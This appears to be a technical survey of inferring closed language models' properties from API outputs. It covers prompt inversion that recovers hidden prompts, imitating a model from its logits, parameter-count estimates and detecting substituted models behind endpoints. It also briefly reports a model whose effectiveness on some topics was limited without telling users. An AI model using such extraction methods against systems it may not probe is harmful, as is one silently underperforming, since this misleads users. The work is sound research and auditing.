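The inverters were trained on about two million prompts, using open Llama models as targets. The table shows how often the best version recovered a prompt word for word from Llama 2 Chat, compared with the best earlier method for each test.

| Hidden prompts | Nazir and colleagues | Best earlier method |
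|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 51.1% | 23.4% |
| Requests for code | 60.5% | 16.9% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | 13.0% | 6.6% |

The unknown linear map doesn't prevent inversion, because it is the same in training and testing. The inverter can learn which vectors go with which prompts without any information about what each direction represents in the target model. The compression also seems to lose nothing. With a single output token, the new method recovered 27.0% of prompts from the base Llama 2 model, compared with 26.6% for the older method.

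Most of the improvement comes from using more output tokens. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they answer, so some of the information about the prompt is also in the visible text. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" in the prompt once "fear" had appeared in the output. For the base Llama 2 model, the best of several requests to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5% of the code prompts, compared with 48.1% for the inverter.

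System messages, the hidden instructions that developers write, were much harder to recover. On a token-overlap score from 0 to 100, the inverter got 38 and 34 on two sets of system messages, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts. It also did poorly on models it had not trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, it scored 38, while a text-only method scored 61. Attacking a closed model would probably require collecting a large training set from that model first.

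### Imitating a model from its logits

The methods so far use one next-token distribution at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a much larger matrix. Each row corresponds to the beginning of a text, such as "The capital of France". Each column corresponds to a possible continuation, such as "is a city called", paired with a candidate next token, such as "Paris". Each entry is that token's logit after the model has read the beginning and the continuation.

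The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of this matrix only when the continuation is empty. With longer continuations, the rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the text. Golowich and colleagues found that low-rank matrices still approximate the matrix well in five trained open models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

In their tests, the *i*th singular value fell roughly in proportion to *i*^−α, with α at about 0.54 for OLMo-7b. When α is above 0.5, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix gets. Below 0.5, the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an α of 0.37, so the structure appears during training. The full matrix is far too big to compute, so the claim about it extrapolates from samples of up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, and the measured 0.54 is only slightly above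 the threshold.

Low rank means that the row for one prompt is close to a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a prompt by combining OLMo-1b's logits on 40,000 scrambled, meaningless prompts. Over 15 tokens, this matched the model's normal predictions more closely than the model itself did when it could see only the last five tokens. But to find the weights, they first had to query the model on the target prompt followed by many scrambled continuations.

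They also prove that a model has a logit matrix of rank *d* exactly when a much simpler machine with *d* numbers in its state can produce the same text distribution. After each token *z*ₜ, the machine multiplies its state by a matrix chosen for that token and position:

*x*ₜ = *A*(*z*ₜ, *t*) *x*ₜ₋₁

It then multiplies the new state by another matrix and applies softmax to get the next token's probabilities. If the original model's rank is exactly *d*, an algorithm can learn to imitate the model closely using a number of logit queries that grows polynomially with *d*, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

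Real models have only approximately low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty's *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the guarantee to that case, but the guarantee requires the approximation error to shrink much faster with rank than it does in practice. In OLMo2-1b, the error falls roughly as 1/*d*^0.1, where *d* is the rank, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned to imitate TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the imitation wrote readable but awkward sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

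An imitation like this does not recover the original model's circuits. Golowich and colleagues prove that the simple machine can copy earlier text, which transformers do with attention. The machine has no attention and no stack of layers, so finding its copying mechanism would not reveal the transformer's. The linear relations between prompts also overlap heavily across different trained models, so they may reflect the language these models learned more than how any one of them works.

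Very similar outputs do not guarantee similar hidden states either. The theorem from Marconato and colleagues applies only when the probabilities match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same probabilities while no linear map closely relates their hidden states. If both models give the right answer a probability of 99.9%, their probabilities for the wrong answers can differ considerably with little effect on the usual measure of distance between distributions. Image classifiers trained on a standard dataset also had similar outputs but dissimilar hidden states.

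### Predicting internal geometry from behavior

Other researchers measure how well outputs predict activations in open models instead of using algebra. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?*, reports that about 40% of the variance in a model's "internal representational structure" can be recovered from its outputs.

The author ran 100 short texts (1,539 tokens in total) through GPT-2 and computed three summaries of the output for each token, including how uncertain the distribution was and how widely the logits varied. A linear regression then used these summaries to predict the hidden state's position along the axis on which the states varied most. At layer 11, the rank correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.65, which means they shared roughly 40% of the variance in their ranks.

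The headline is too strong, because the result covers only one axis out of 768 in one small model from 2019. The squared rank correlation also gives the share of variance explained in the ranks, not in the activations. Computing the summaries required the full set of logits, which commercial APIs do not return.

The correlation was already 0.36 at layer 0, where GPT-2's state depends only on the current token and its position. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the input, and the post reports no baseline that would isolate that part. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models. The rejection does not make the numbers wrong, but nobody seems to have replicated them.

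In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger study with proper baselines. They tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it saw one noun and named five related words.

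For each task, the researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar responses. They compared these similarities with the angles between the model's hidden states for the same nouns. One baseline averaged the hidden-state similarities from the other seven models, and another used FastText, an older set of word vectors.

| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's hidden states |
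|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A model's forced choices contain information about its hidden states, but other models' hidden states contain more. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for held-out nouns, the baselines explained about 57% of the variance. Adding the model's forced choices raised this by about two percentage points on average, and adding free associations raised it by almost nothing. An outsider trying to estimate how a closed model represents nouns would probably do better to average the similarities from some open models than to run a million trials on the closed one. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, which the outsider could not check.

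Forced choices are also less reliable for finding a noun's nearest neighbors than the overall correlation suggests. On average, they identified one of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the hidden states. The study covers only frequent English nouns, and its correlations do not establish that the measured similarities cause the model's choices.

### Identical answers from different states

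Suppose one prompt sets register *a* to 3 and register *b* to 5, and another sets *a* to 3 and *b* to 9. A model asked for the value of *a* should answer 3 both times. If the next instruction copies *b* into *a*, the correct answers become 5 and 9, so a model that gets both right must have kept track of a difference that did not appear in its first answers.

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) built many pairs of this kind from small programs, networks of relations and logical proofs. They recorded the model's hidden state before choosing the next instruction, then compared states by the model's responses to a range of possible instructions. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B. When they transplanted a compact code extracted from one prompt's hidden state into another's, the later answer changed as intended in about 91% of cases. This is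 good evidence that the model uses the hidden difference, but the test needed access to activations.

Log-probabilities are of limited use because the only hidden state they can reveal, the output of the last layer, affects later tokens only through the token the model draws from it. When a model processes a new token, its attention steps use what the layers computed at earlier positions, except for the last layer's output, which goes only to the final matrix.

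An outsider can often reveal the difference by asking more questions, and one follow-up is enough in the register example. But Ma and colleagues note that their groups of equivalent states depend on the instructions they tried, and a new instruction could separate two states that behaved the same under all the others.

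## Estimating how many parameters a closed model has

The rank method measures a model's width, but competitors and researchers usually want the total parameter count. That total can't be derived algebraically from API outputs, so every published estimate relies on an assumption about the model's design, the hardware it runs on or the way it was trained.

### From width to total size

The simplest approach is to estimate the parameter count from the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width suggests that the model has about 7 billion parameters, unless it is a mixture of experts.

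In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward step accounts for about 10.5*d*² of the 13*d*² parameters in each layer, where *d* is the width. Replacing each feed-forward step with eight experts of the same size would raise the total from 8 billion parameters to about 47 billion, and using 64 experts would raise it to about 363 billion. The final matrix would have the same shape in all three models, so measuring the width would give the same result for each.

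In October 2023, a Microsoft paper on code generation gave a different figure for ChatGPT, 20 billion parameters. This looked like a leak because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI. The authors then withdrew the paper, saying they had no direct knowledge of the number and had taken it from a Forbes article. That article came out in February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo. The 20 billion figure is therefore not independent evidence of the model's size.

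### From price and speed

Another approach uses an API's speed and price. To generate a token, the hardware has to read the model's active weights from memory, which limits how fast it can produce text. Suppose a provider's chips can read 20 trillion bytes per second and a user receives 100 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most 200 billion active parameters if each takes one byte, or 100 billion if each takes two.

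An outsider usually doesn't know which chips the provider uses or what number format the weights are stored in. Some providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The chips then read the large model's weights once for several tokens, so the calculation above no longer gives an upper limit. Prices are even harder to interpret, because a provider spreads the cost of each read over many customers and adds an unknown margin. For a mixture-of-experts model, both methods mainly estimate the active parameters, and the total could be many times larger.

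*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of parameter-count estimates based on price and speed at more than a factor of two. Li instead proposed measuring how many obscure facts a model knows.

### Counting obscure facts

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the year a particular museum opened can't be derived, so a model has to store it in its weights. Earlier experiments found that transformers can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to store more facts.

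Li built a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A question's tier depends on the smallest of six "landmark" models that answered it correctly.

| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? |
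| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the first two tiers. Li took most of the harder ones from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer science researchers. For the questions about researchers, a model had to name the researcher's field and one paper, institution or colleague.

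He dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one did not. He took this as a sign that a question was ambiguous, which is often reasonable. But this filter also removes some valid questions that a smaller model can answer and a larger one can't, so the test partly builds in the relation between size and knowledge that it is supposed to measure.

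The storage limit alone provides almost no information about a model's size. Li calculates that picking a founding year from about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,400 such answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The estimate therefore also depends on assuming that a model which knows these facts knows a huge number of other equally obscure ones. It further assumes that companies train their models on similar enough data, in similar enough ways, that models which know equally obscure facts are the same size.

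### The 9.7 trillion estimate

A correct answer scored 1, a refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. A model that named a researcher's field but gave no supporting detail got half a point. Li averaged the scores within each tier, then averaged the seven tiers to get an overall score *A*. He fitted a line to 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

*A* = 0.147 log₁₀ *N* + 0.132

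Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 14.7 percentage points higher. The line accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917).

Li then left out each model in turn, refitted the line and used it to predict the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 87.6% of predictions were within a factor of three. Some errors were much larger. The method estimated Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

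GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10^3.99 billion is about 9.8 trillion parameters. With unrounded coefficients, Li got 9.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The 9.7 trillion figure circulated widely on social media.

Because the line relates the score to the logarithm of the size, a small change in the score changes the size estimate a lot. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.05/0.147), or about 2.2. Across 1,400 questions, a model could gain 0.05 by refusing to answer 70 questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong, or by getting 35 of them right.

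Turning on reasoning also changed the estimates, although it doesn't add parameters. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.4 trillion parameters with reasoning off and 5.3 trillion with it on. Li's main results generally used the higher-scoring version of each model.

### What the reanalysis found

Two researchers reran Li's code and published a reanalysis on LessWrong. They found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper specified that tier scores could be negative.

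Suppose a small model gets 20 of a tier's 200 questions right, refuses 20 and gets 160 wrong. Its score for that tier is (20 − 160)/200, or −0.70. A floor of zero raises the tier score to 0, which adds 0.10 to the model's overall score. Small models are more likely than large ones to give a wrong answer rather than refuse, so the floor raised their scores most and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. With the corrections, the slope was about 0.28 instead of 0.147.

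The researchers also flagged 131 questions (9.4% of the total), most of them hard, as ambiguous or wrong. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations. Another asked when Oxford University was founded, which has no single answer because teaching began there long before the university received its charter.

Removing the floor and the flagged questions reduced the estimates for the top closed models several-fold.

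| Model | Known size | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |

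The corrected line fits the open models less well, with an R² of 0.815. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters. The researchers took the change as evidence that the method's results depend too much on how the test is scored, and did not present 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

### Li's reply

Li accepted the criticism and posted results for more settings. He varied the penalty for a wrong answer, whether tier scores had a floor, and whether he fitted the line to all 89 open models or only the 37 mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the estimates for GPT-5.5, with the R² of each fit in parentheses.

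| Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | All open models | Mixture-of-experts models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 7.6 trillion (0.908) | 10.4 trillion (0.673) |
| −0.5 | Yes | 8.3 trillion (0.920) | 8.4 trillion (0.777) |
| −0.5 | No | 3.1 trillion (0.878) | 4.2 trillion (0.826) |
| −1 | Yes | 8.8 trillion (0.917) | 7.8 trillion (0.792) |
| −1 | No | 1.9 trillion (0.784) | 2.6 trillion (0.802) |

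The fourth row uses the original settings. It gives 8.8 trillion parameters instead of the headline figure of 9.7 trillion because the headline figure came from GPT-5.5 with reasoning on.

Li chose his settings to maximize R², but that rule gives different estimates depending on which models are fitted. The fit with the highest R² puts GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters when it uses all open models, and at 4.2 trillion when it uses only mixture-of-experts models. GPT-5.5 may well be a mixture-of-experts model.

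He conceded that the spread was too wide to justify a single figure and that he should have published a range. He also wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days and posted them without outside review.

Li later revised the paper, removing the penalty for wrong answers, cleaning up the questions and adding four open models to the fit. Without the penalty, no score can be negative, so the floor no longer matters. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters. Removing the penalty alone gave 7.6 trillion.

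Removing the penalty creates another problem, because a refusal now counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions and scored 51.1% overall, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15% and scored 72.6%. On the revised line, which has a slope of 0.159, that gap in scores would imply that the older model is about 22 times larger. Li thinks most of the gap probably comes from refusals, which seems far more plausible than such a large difference in size.

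### Why a good fit wasn't enough

The open models span four orders of magnitude in size, so a line can have a high R² and still be wrong by a factor of three for many of them. Leaving out one model at a time is a better test, but it tests the line only on open models, often with close relatives left in the fit. When Li left out Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the fit still included Llama 3.3 70B. Closed models may differ from open ones in their training data and in how readily they refuse to answer, and this test does not measure how such differences affect the estimates.

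The largest estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. Li's data included very few open models with a trillion parameters or more, and none above 1.6 trillion. In his original results, the open models' tier 6 scores barely changed with size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 1.0% on that tier, while GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. Tier 6 added 5.5 percentage points to GPT-5.5's overall score, enough to multiply its estimated size by about 2.4. GPT-5.5 clearly recalls many facts that the open models don't, but the open models' scores provide no evidence of how many extra parameters that takes.

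Even within the range of the data, the method can fail badly for large models. Using the revised line, Li estimates DeepSeek V4 Pro at 2.2 trillion parameters with reasoning on and 181 billion with it off. Li's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, is 1.5 trillion.

Some of the findings held up better than the estimates for closed models. Larger open models know more obscure facts, and newer ones don't seem to know more for their size. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.2 percentage points a month at a fixed size. He found a change of −0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

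This result held in every check in the reanalysis, including removing the floor and controlling for the company that made each model. It is useful for estimating size because, if it were false, a line fitted to older models would overestimate the size of newer ones. But a company could still decide that obscure facts are not worth learning, and the method would then underestimate the size of its models.

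Li also found that the scores of mixture-of-experts models tracked total parameters better than active ones, with an R² of 0.79 compared with 0.51. This suggests that facts are stored across all the experts. The R² gap overstates the difference, because most of the active counts fall between 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation to explain. On held-out models, the median error in predicted size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

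### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only the smallest size a closed model could have and which of two models is larger. It measures how well models continue texts that nearly all of them were trained on, such as *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, rather than asking them about obscure facts.

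The method's two stated assumptions are that every model saw the famous texts about equally often in training, and that size has a larger effect on how well a model predicts them than all other differences between models combined.

Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts and asked each model for the next word. He also used four obscure texts as a baseline for general predictive ability. For each model, this produced 444 accuracy figures, half of them with the baseline subtracted. He reduced these to a single number *z*, the position along the direction in which the models differed most, and fitted a curve to 19 open dense models (models without experts):

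*N* = 41.18 *e*^(0.62*z*)

*N* is again in billions, and raising *z* by 1 multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When he left each model out of the fit in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves the curve's estimate to get a lower bound.

The second test compares two models directly. For each text, Nikolić calculates how much more accurate one model is than the other. He then checks how often a total advantage that large would arise if the sign of each text's difference were random. Among the dense models, about 91% of the test's positive results were correct. For a closed model, he finds the largest dense model that it significantly outperforms and takes that model's size as a second lower bound. The final bound is the higher of the two.

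On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, none of the final lower bounds exceeded the true size. Some came close, such as 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion. Others were far too low to be informative, such as 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion.

Nikolić argues that a mixture of experts cannot perform better than a dense model with the same total parameters, so the curve should never overestimate its size. But the curve overestimated WizardLM-2 at 302 billion parameters, and the lower bound was valid only because he halved the estimate. The bounds held for the models he tested, but a model that had seen the famous texts unusually often could be smaller than its bound.

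His evidence for equal exposure is also indirect. The order of the famous texts from easiest to hardest to predict was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But the order could be the same for two companies' models even if one had been trained on every famous text twice as often as the other.

| Closed model | Lower bound (billions) | Curve's estimate (billions) |
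|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 | 638 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 | 435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 17 |

The largest dense models in the comparison had 405 billion parameters, so the direct test could not give a higher bound. This may be why Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash have the same figure.

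Equal lower bounds are weak evidence of equal sizes. Four of the open models Nikolić tested got a lower bound of exactly 111 billion parameters, but their true sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 got the same bound, which Nikolić interprets as a sign that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger.

The size orderings are also less reliable for mixtures of experts. The curve ranks MiMo-V2-Pro below WizardLM-2, although MiMo has more than five times as many parameters. Nikolić validated the direct test's orderings only on dense models, and an outsider often doesn't know whether a closed model is dense.

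Nikolić's and Li's results sometimes move in opposite directions from one model version to the next. Li's original estimates fell from 158 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 65 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bounds rose from 35 to 49 billion. Li attributes the newer model's lower score to its refusing more questions. That is a reason to trust the direction of Nikolić's result over Li's here, though neither result establishes that the newer Haiku is larger.

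The methods also give very different estimates for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its width suggests about 7 billion parameters if it is a typical dense model. Nikolić estimates 9 billion or more. On Li's revised test it scored 62.2%, which corresponds to about 245 billion on his line. A mixture of experts with a width of 4,096 could have that many parameters and still satisfy Nikolić's bound. A dense model of around 10 billion parameters that had learned unusually many facts would also fit the results. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count.

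## Telling which model is behind an endpoint

All these size estimates assume that an endpoint, the web address that receives a program's requests, serves the advertised model. Users can't see which model produces the responses. Many endpoints belong to resellers, who could save money by running a smaller model or a compressed copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it bills for.

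### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B. He said it was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on synthetic data from the startup Glaive, and called it the world's top open-source model. He reported a score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems.

Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, found that the weights Shumer had uploaded did worse than the original Llama model. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the evaluator access to a private API, which did better. According to Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter, Artificial Analysis said it could not verify which model that API was running.

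OpenRouter was also passing its customers' requests to Shumer's API, and some customers concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was answering. In a Hugging Face thread that gileneo started, users listed their evidence, including the way the model split text into tokens, its system message, its answers to questions about its identity, and a filter that seemed to replace the word "Claude".

The tokenizer evidence was the strongest. Claude and Llama split text differently, and further training doesn't normally change a model's tokenizer. A user can ask two endpoints to repeat the same passage with a limit of 20 tokens and compare where the text stops. If Reflection repeatedly stopped where Claude did and Llama did not, it was probably not a Llama model, regardless of how it had been trained to identify itself. A match between two tokenizers is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because any company can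 adopt an open tokenizer. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study of model pairs from the same and different families, makes a similar point in its title.

A filter on the word "Claude" would also be suspicious, because nobody would install one unless they expected the word to appear. But it would be equally useful to someone whose Llama model had picked up the name from Claude's outputs, so it is better evidence of concealment than of which weights were running.

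The model's answers about its identity were the weakest evidence. According to AINews (2024), a digest of online discussions, they changed over a few days from Claude to OpenAI and then to Llama. The changes are more informative than any one answer, because the same weights with the same system message should keep giving roughly the same mix of answers. Something at the endpoint had probably changed, though a new system message alone could explain the difference.

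About a month later, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem along with weights, training data and evaluation code. VentureBeat (2024) reported that he had found a bug that inflated some of the scores. The corrected GSM8K score was 95.22%, and the score on MATH, a harder test, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of the strange behavior but denied that the API had used Claude or filtered any words. He said the API ran on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers.

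The post-mortem established that some of the original scores were wrong, but files published in October can't show which model the API was serving in early September. One Reddit user speculated that Chaudhary had had time to train a new model to call itself Claude. The released files don't rule this out, though Glaive's server logs or Anthropic's account records might. If users ran the tokenizer tests correctly, the results are hard to reconcile with Chaudhary's denial.

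### Models that give the wrong name

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. Many took this as a sign of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Ordinary training on web pages could also produce that answer, because since late 2022 people have posted many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Unless its developer trains it to give a particular name, a model asked what it is may give the name that most often follows that question in its training data.

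iFlytek, another Chinese company, offered much the same explanation when its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, recount this case and others that distillation from a rival doesn't easily explain. GPT-4, for instance, called itself GPT-3. Text from before GPT-4's release would have contained the older name far more often.

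One study tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. Their outputs were clearly different from those of other models, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination rather than reuse. This is good evidence that the companies weren't just relabeling someone else's model. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs can still write quite differently from it.

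In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with models from the Allen Institute for AI and ByteDance naming both OpenAI and Anthropic. One model that named DeepSeek came from TNG, a German company that builds models by merging DeepSeek's open weights, so its answer was partly right about its origin, but nothing in the answer distinguishes it from the others. The adversarial prompts in *STEMMA* (2026) produced a similar pattern, with most of the models that misidentified themselves naming Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

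Newer models are better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, tested under false names, gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. Older models without reasoning were so easy to confuse that the researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for experiments that required changing how a model identified itself. The expected name is therefore not very strong evidence either, since a reseller can put "You are Claude" in the system message.

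In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude, citing account and traffic records that outsiders can't see. It said one network of resellers had run tens of thousands of accounts at once (Fortune, 2026).

### Comparing samples of text

Comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a known model is more reliable. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs only text from the API.

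The user first chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the API and from a reference copy of the model, with the same sampling settings. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the API doesn't return separate tokens). The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

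MMD = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

Suppose the reference gives "the red house" and "the red barn" for one prompt, and the API gives "a blue house" and "a blue barn". The two reference answers match at two positions, and so do the two API answers. Comparing each reference answer with each API answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

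To see whether 3 is unusually large, the user pools the four answers and divides them into two pairs in every other possible way. The other two divisions give 0 and −3, so the real division gives the highest value. With only three divisions, though, this would happen by chance a third of the time. With hundreds of answers, there are too many divisions to try every one, so the user shuffles the labels at random many times and checks how often the result exceeds the real value.

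Gao and colleagues tested this on 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of 10 answers per snippet from each source and up to 50 tokens per answer. They tried to detect watermarked models and quantized models, whose weights are rounded to save memory. They allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, and the median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference that few users would care about.

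The test also had a better than even chance of detecting that Llama-3 8B had been trained for 42 more steps, even when that training used only code and the test used only Wikipedia. When the researchers swapped in a different model, the test detected the swap every time, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11. The Wikipedia test cost $0.14 on the most expensive endpoint.

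Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. In the paper's example, the reference model continues a passage about a book in several different ways, while every Perplexity answer gives the same publisher and year. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of a less varied distribution. A lower temperature could produce that with Meta's weights unchanged, so the samples suggest a difference in sampling settings rather than another model.

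Fireworks, whose Llama-3.1 8B endpoint failed on coding and instruction prompts, had disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar prompts. Caching can make a sample less varied without changing the model. Together, which had disclosed that it quantized models, passed every test, so a pass doesn't establish that the weights are identical. (Liang co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

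A failed test doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse, either. On coding problems, the size of the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

Dishonest providers could make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The MMD is a squared distance, so diverting one request in ten makes its expected value 100 times smaller than diverting all of them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this tactic and another, in which providers recognize benchmark questions and answer them with the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, aims both to detect full substitution and to estimate the share of diverted requests.

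The choice of prompts matters even when nobody is trying to beat a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in 2026, Anthropic's apps sent some prompts for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 because classifiers had flagged them for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a log, not in the answer. Anthropic's system card also described limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic had made this policy visible after an outcry. An audit that used snippets of Wikipedia would probably have missed both the switch and the limits.

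*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test from Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test ranks the answers using the probabilities that the local copy assigns to their tokens. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. DiFR's own method uses a shared random seed, which lets the auditor predict nearly every token the model should draw. The provider must cooperate, or at least expose the seed.

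*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models without a local copy. It uses requests such as "Name a color" and compares the one-word answers with those that 94 known models gave earlier. With forty answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. A model that isn't among the 94 has no correct match. The paper also notes that a default system prompt or a different reasoning setting can change the answers even if the weights are the same.

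All of these methods need a trustworthy reference. Users can download one for an open model, but for a closed model the best available reference is usually an earlier sample from the same company's API. Comparing against that sample can show that the model has changed, but not which model was originally there.

### Signatures in log-probabilities

When an API returns enough log-probabilities, a single response can reveal which model produced it. In the toy model with five tokens and a width of 2, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's. Finlayson and colleagues call such relations a linear signature. The signature is easy to forge, because anyone with enough outputs can work out the relations and invent logits that satisfy them.

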